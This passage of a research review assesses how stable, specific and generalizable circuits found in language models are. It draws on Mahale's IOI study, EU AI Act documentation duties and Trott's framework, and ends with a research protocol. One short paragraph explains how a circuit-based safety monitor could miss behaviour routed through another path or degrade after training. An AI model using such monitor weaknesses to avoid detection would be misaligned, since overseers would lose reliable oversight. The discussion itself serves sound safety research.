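3. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts. Compare the loss with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and make-up.
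4. Remove the other five tasks' circuits, one at a time, and measure the damage to this task.

They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. They then repeated everything with individual neurons inside MLP blocks instead of whole components.

| Parts and method | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Accuracy lost beyond a random set, as a share of the baseline | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
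|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits found with EAP-IG are consistent and important but not specific. Removing the addition circuit harms performance on the science questions about as much as removing the science circuit does. Neuron circuits are specific, but only about 4% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit recur in half of the prompts. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced activations with average values instead of zeros.

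The 4% is low but well above chance. Each prompt's circuit contains a tenth of the neurons, and if they were chosen at random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The recurring neurons also matter, since removing them cuts the model's accuracy by about half.

IOI was an exception, because removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with learned features in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, that would be a serious problem for a single feature-level account of IOI. However, each prompt's own set contained roughly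 1,100 to 3,100 features, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more features.

### Why component circuits look alike

The EAP-IG circuits lack specificity in large part because they contain so many MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its 24-component circuits contain 20 to 24 of them on average, depending on the task. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin any task. Too few blocks also remain outside the circuit to build a random set of the same make-up, so the necessity figures for this model are uncertain. The circuits in the Llama and Qwen models also contain most of the MLP blocks.

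In the Gemma models, RelP's circuits depend less on MLP blocks, and the extra loss from removing a task's own circuit rises to 13–14 points. But removing those circuits does little more damage than removing random sets, so they are a weak test of whether an important circuit can be specific.

Li and Subramani found components that matter much more to addition than to other tasks. They compared pairs of tasks, using only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. When they removed the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the other task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the components shared by both circuits did the most damage.

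In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker, and the other two attended to the words relevant to each task.

The test removes whole components, so it can't show whether the edges between them are specific to a task. Two tasks could use the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Changing the discovery method also changes a circuit's components more than changing the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

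### Two analysts, one model

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using different but defensible settings would explain the same model in the same way. He varied seven analysis choices for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, taking every option from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and a statement about it, such as "late layers, sparse".

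When no choice was held fixed, 73.2% of pairs of analysts gave different statements. The table shows how often pairs still differed when both analysts made the same choice.

| Choice fixed | Options | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
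| Prompt version | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed for sampling prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The evaluation metric mattered most, but no single choice accounts for the disagreement. The prompt version made less difference than any of the five choices about method, though the study included only two versions.

The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), and the second most common was "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale calls these contradictory, but much of the conflict comes from circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same statement, which the counts imply was "early layers, distributed". The sparse statements come mostly from circuits with 10 edges. If a small circuit near the output lies inside a larger one that extends to earlier layers, both descriptions could be fair.

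Size explains only part of the disagreement. Statements still differed in 27.46% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, compared with 42.30% for random circuits. The circuits themselves differ much more than the statements do. The median pair shares 4% of its edges, and the mean overlap is 14%. This low overlap is partly due to size, since about 18% of pairs combine a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, and their overlap can't exceed 0.1%.

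### Interchangeable or unrelated?

Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa = 0.0146). He treats this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that structurally different circuits work on each other's prompts. He argues that if discovery methods merely picked from a set of interchangeable circuits, those circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

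But the two results measure different things. Two circuits that are each 95% accurate but make unrelated mistakes have a kappa of zero, yet they would count as interchangeable in a transfer test. Low kappa shows that circuits make different mistakes. This could be because they use different mechanisms, or because removing different edges damages the same mechanism in different ways.

Many of the circuits in the IOI study also hardly worked. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. Two circuits that guess between two names have only their average score in common. In the copying task used by Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, a broken circuit scores close to zero, because the right word has to rank above every other word in the vocabulary.

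The discovery methods also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, whose circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy in Pythia models above 160 million parameters. EAP-IG circuits of the same size did far worse. They point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. Mahale used methods from the same family as EAP-IG.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Working circuits from one method can be interchangeable even if the full range of published settings also produces circuits that do not work. A direct comparison would keep only circuits of similar size and high accuracy, then measure both transfer and kappa on the same task. Circuits that differ only in their seed would provide the baseline.

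### Circuits as technical documentation

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (Annex IV). Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Mahale argues that a provider could use a circuit as evidence for such an account only if another analyst would reach a compatible one.

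He proposes a test, which he calls filability. The provider lists the defensible settings, runs the analysis under all of them and finds the most common statement. If that statement accounts for a share $\pi^*$ of the results, the evidence passes when

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement a regulator would tolerate. The loosest tolerance he considers is 20%, so the most common statement needs a share of at least 80%. On IOI it reached 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, with only two possible versions, reached just 72.9%.

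With this test, a regulator needn't decide which settings are correct. But the share depends on how many options someone lists for each choice, and settings that produce a useless circuit count as much as the others. The result would be easier to interpret if only circuits that can do the task counted. Mahale's figures also come from one small model on one task, and by August 2026 he had planned but not run a replication on Pythia-160M.

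The documentation duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

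The change covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those sections include Article 11, which requires the documentation described in Annex IV. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The amendment also simplifies the documentation that smaller firms must provide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

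The wording quoted from Annex IV doesn't mention circuits, so a provider could describe a system's logic through its design, training data and tested behaviour. Unstable circuits are a problem for providers who choose to rely on them, but they don't make the duty impossible to meet.

### When do two models share a circuit?

Claims about models in general raise another difficulty, because it isn't obvious what would make circuits in two models the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which they might correspond:

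- **Function:** their components do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they occupy similar layers, counted either from the start or as a fraction of the model's depth.
- **Relations:** their components connect to other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott treats similar function as the minimum for calling two circuits alike. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott's less technical account, gives the example of knocking out a circuit in each model and finding similar changes in behaviour. The other four kinds of similarity can strengthen the case, but the circuits needn't match in all of them.

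Two models can meet this minimum without sharing an algorithm. The clock and pizza networks both add numbers correctly, and removing the relevant circuit from either would stop it from doing so, but they combine the numbers differently. Anyone who claims that two models share a circuit therefore has to specify whether the circuits do the same job, have the same wiring pattern or follow the same procedure.

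Trott tested two of the five correspondences on heads that attend to the previous token, which he calls 1-back heads. He studied Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine seeds, at 16 points in training. On English stories, he measured the average attention that each head $h$ pays to the token just before the current one:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

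Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence, and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $i-1$.

Strong 1-back heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size of model. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token. The layer in which the heads appeared varied more than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

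The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes averaged 0.95. Correlation is a lenient measure here, since any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. Agreement on when they rise is better evidence. Trott also acknowledges that the study measures where heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, so it doesn't establish the functional match that he considers essential.

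His approach would still help with claims that sound broader than their evidence supports. Researchers who find a circuit in two heads of GPT-2 small can't expect the same head numbers in another model. They could predict that other models will have heads in the middle layers that do the same job and read from a previous-token head, and then test each part of that prediction separately.

### Benchmarks, edits and monitors

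A benchmark that rewards the smallest circuit above a set accuracy may favour the wrong explanation. With a threshold of 85%, it would rank the three-edge IOI circuit above the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. But the small circuit is a worse guide to how the intact model works, because the model can perform the task without it.

Benchmarks that accept only one circuit as correct have a similar problem. If the reference were one of the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found with 4.1% overlap, a method that returned the other would appear to fail, even though both circuits got every prompt right. Models compiled from known programs partly avoid this problem because researchers know the intended mechanism, but a method that works on them may not work on trained models.

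A circuit-finding method's results may not carry over between tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a variant of EAP-IG has the best average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), but EAP-IG did badly on their copying task at small circuit sizes. A more useful benchmark would also score how well a circuit transfers to new prompts, how often its edges recur and how much removing it hurts performance on other tasks.

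Editing a model through a circuit will have side effects if many tasks rely on the edited component, and it may fail if another path can do the same job, as the Backup Name Mover Heads can in GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani raise the concern about side effects for methods that change particular weight matrices to alter a fact. They also cite earlier evidence that finding where a model stores a fact doesn't reliably show where to edit it. Methods that change a direction in the residual stream don't alter whole components, so the ablation results apply to them less directly.

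A monitor that tracks one circuit for signs of a behaviour could miss the behaviour when the model uses another path, and could raise false alarms if the components it tracks are active in every task. It might also stop working after further training. In the code model that Wilam studied, the neurons that carried a construct early in training had no detectable effect on it by the end. None of these ablation studies tested a monitor, so a developer would need to measure missed cases and false alarms on reworded prompts, and again after each update.

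A model that refuses harmful requests under every tested wording may rely on one general mechanism for refusal or on several narrower ones. Its developer can report these refusals as evidence that the model will behave safely on similar prompts. To claim that a particular mechanism ensures the refusals, the developer would have to intervene on it and show that it works across the same range of prompts.

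### What defenders of circuits can say

Circuits can be unstable without being arbitrary. Even in Mahale's study, where the settings vary widely, the average overlap was about 45 times that expected by chance for circuits of median size. In most tasks, disabling the components that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG did far more damage than disabling random ones, although the random sets weren't always a fair comparison. A circuit can point to parts of the model that affect the answer even if its exact edges change from run to run.

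Shared components may also be a sign that the model works well. Li and Subramani consider the possibility that training produces general operations, such as retrieving a word or linking a name to a role, which models reuse across tasks. Earlier researchers found that the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. The same overlap could also appear if both tasks merely needed some general-purpose heads. Testing an unrelated task would help distinguish the two explanations.

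The best defence of circuit-based explanations is that a claim about an algorithm can remain true when the edges that carry it out change. Tigges and colleagues found that the main steps of the IOI algorithm stayed in place during training while individual heads changed roles. Wang and colleagues used their description of the algorithm to correctly predict that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes when both names were repeated.

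But an algorithm can also fail to explain the behaviour when the circuit seems intact. On the harder prompts that Nainani and colleagues tested, the same heads remained important even though discarding repeated names no longer gave the answer. Researchers therefore can't infer the algorithm from a list of heads, and have to test it by intervening on the information it uses or by predicting new behaviour.

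### A working protocol

These results suggest a procedure for researchers who want to claim more than sufficiency:

1. **State the range of prompts.** List the templates, name orders, languages and difficulty levels, and check that the model does the task in each. A circuit from a mixed dataset can hide differences between them, so keep the groups separate at first.
2. **Extract several circuits per group.** Use new prompts each time. Repeat the process with a second discovery method and at least one other kind of ablation, and report the settings that failed to produce a working circuit.
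3. **Take a majority vote.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. With five independent runs, an edge that each run finds 90% of the time has a 99% chance of appearing in at least three. An edge that each run finds 20% of the time has a 6% chance. CIRCUS and Certified Circuits apply similar votes to thresholds and to samples of the data.
4. **Test the result at the level of edges.** The vote may leave out a connection that the circuit needs, so run the final circuit on new prompts with only its selected edges active. Compare it with random and rival circuits of the same size.
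5. **Test transfer in both directions.** Run each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts, and compare the scores with those on new prompts from its own group. Check circuits of equal size before treating a failure as a sign of a different mechanism.
6. **Intervene on the intact model.** Remove the circuit and measure the damage to unrelated tasks as well as its own. Then change the information it carries, before the model has settled on its answer, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

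The vote has to take place separately within each group of prompts, because a vote across mixed groups could remove edges that the model uses for only one name order. The transfer tests can then show whether these differences between name orders matter.

The number of experiments needed depends on how close the result is to the chosen threshold. The lower bound from He and colleagues gives a minimum number for claims about success rates. A few hundred prompts may be too few to distinguish a 91% success rate from 90%.

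A claim that passes these tests can still be quite narrow. For example, a researcher might report that when an English prompt contains two names and repeats one of them, GPT-2 small uses a certain set of attention heads to pass on which name is repeated, whichever order the names appear in. Prompts that repeat both names and prompts in French would need their own tests.
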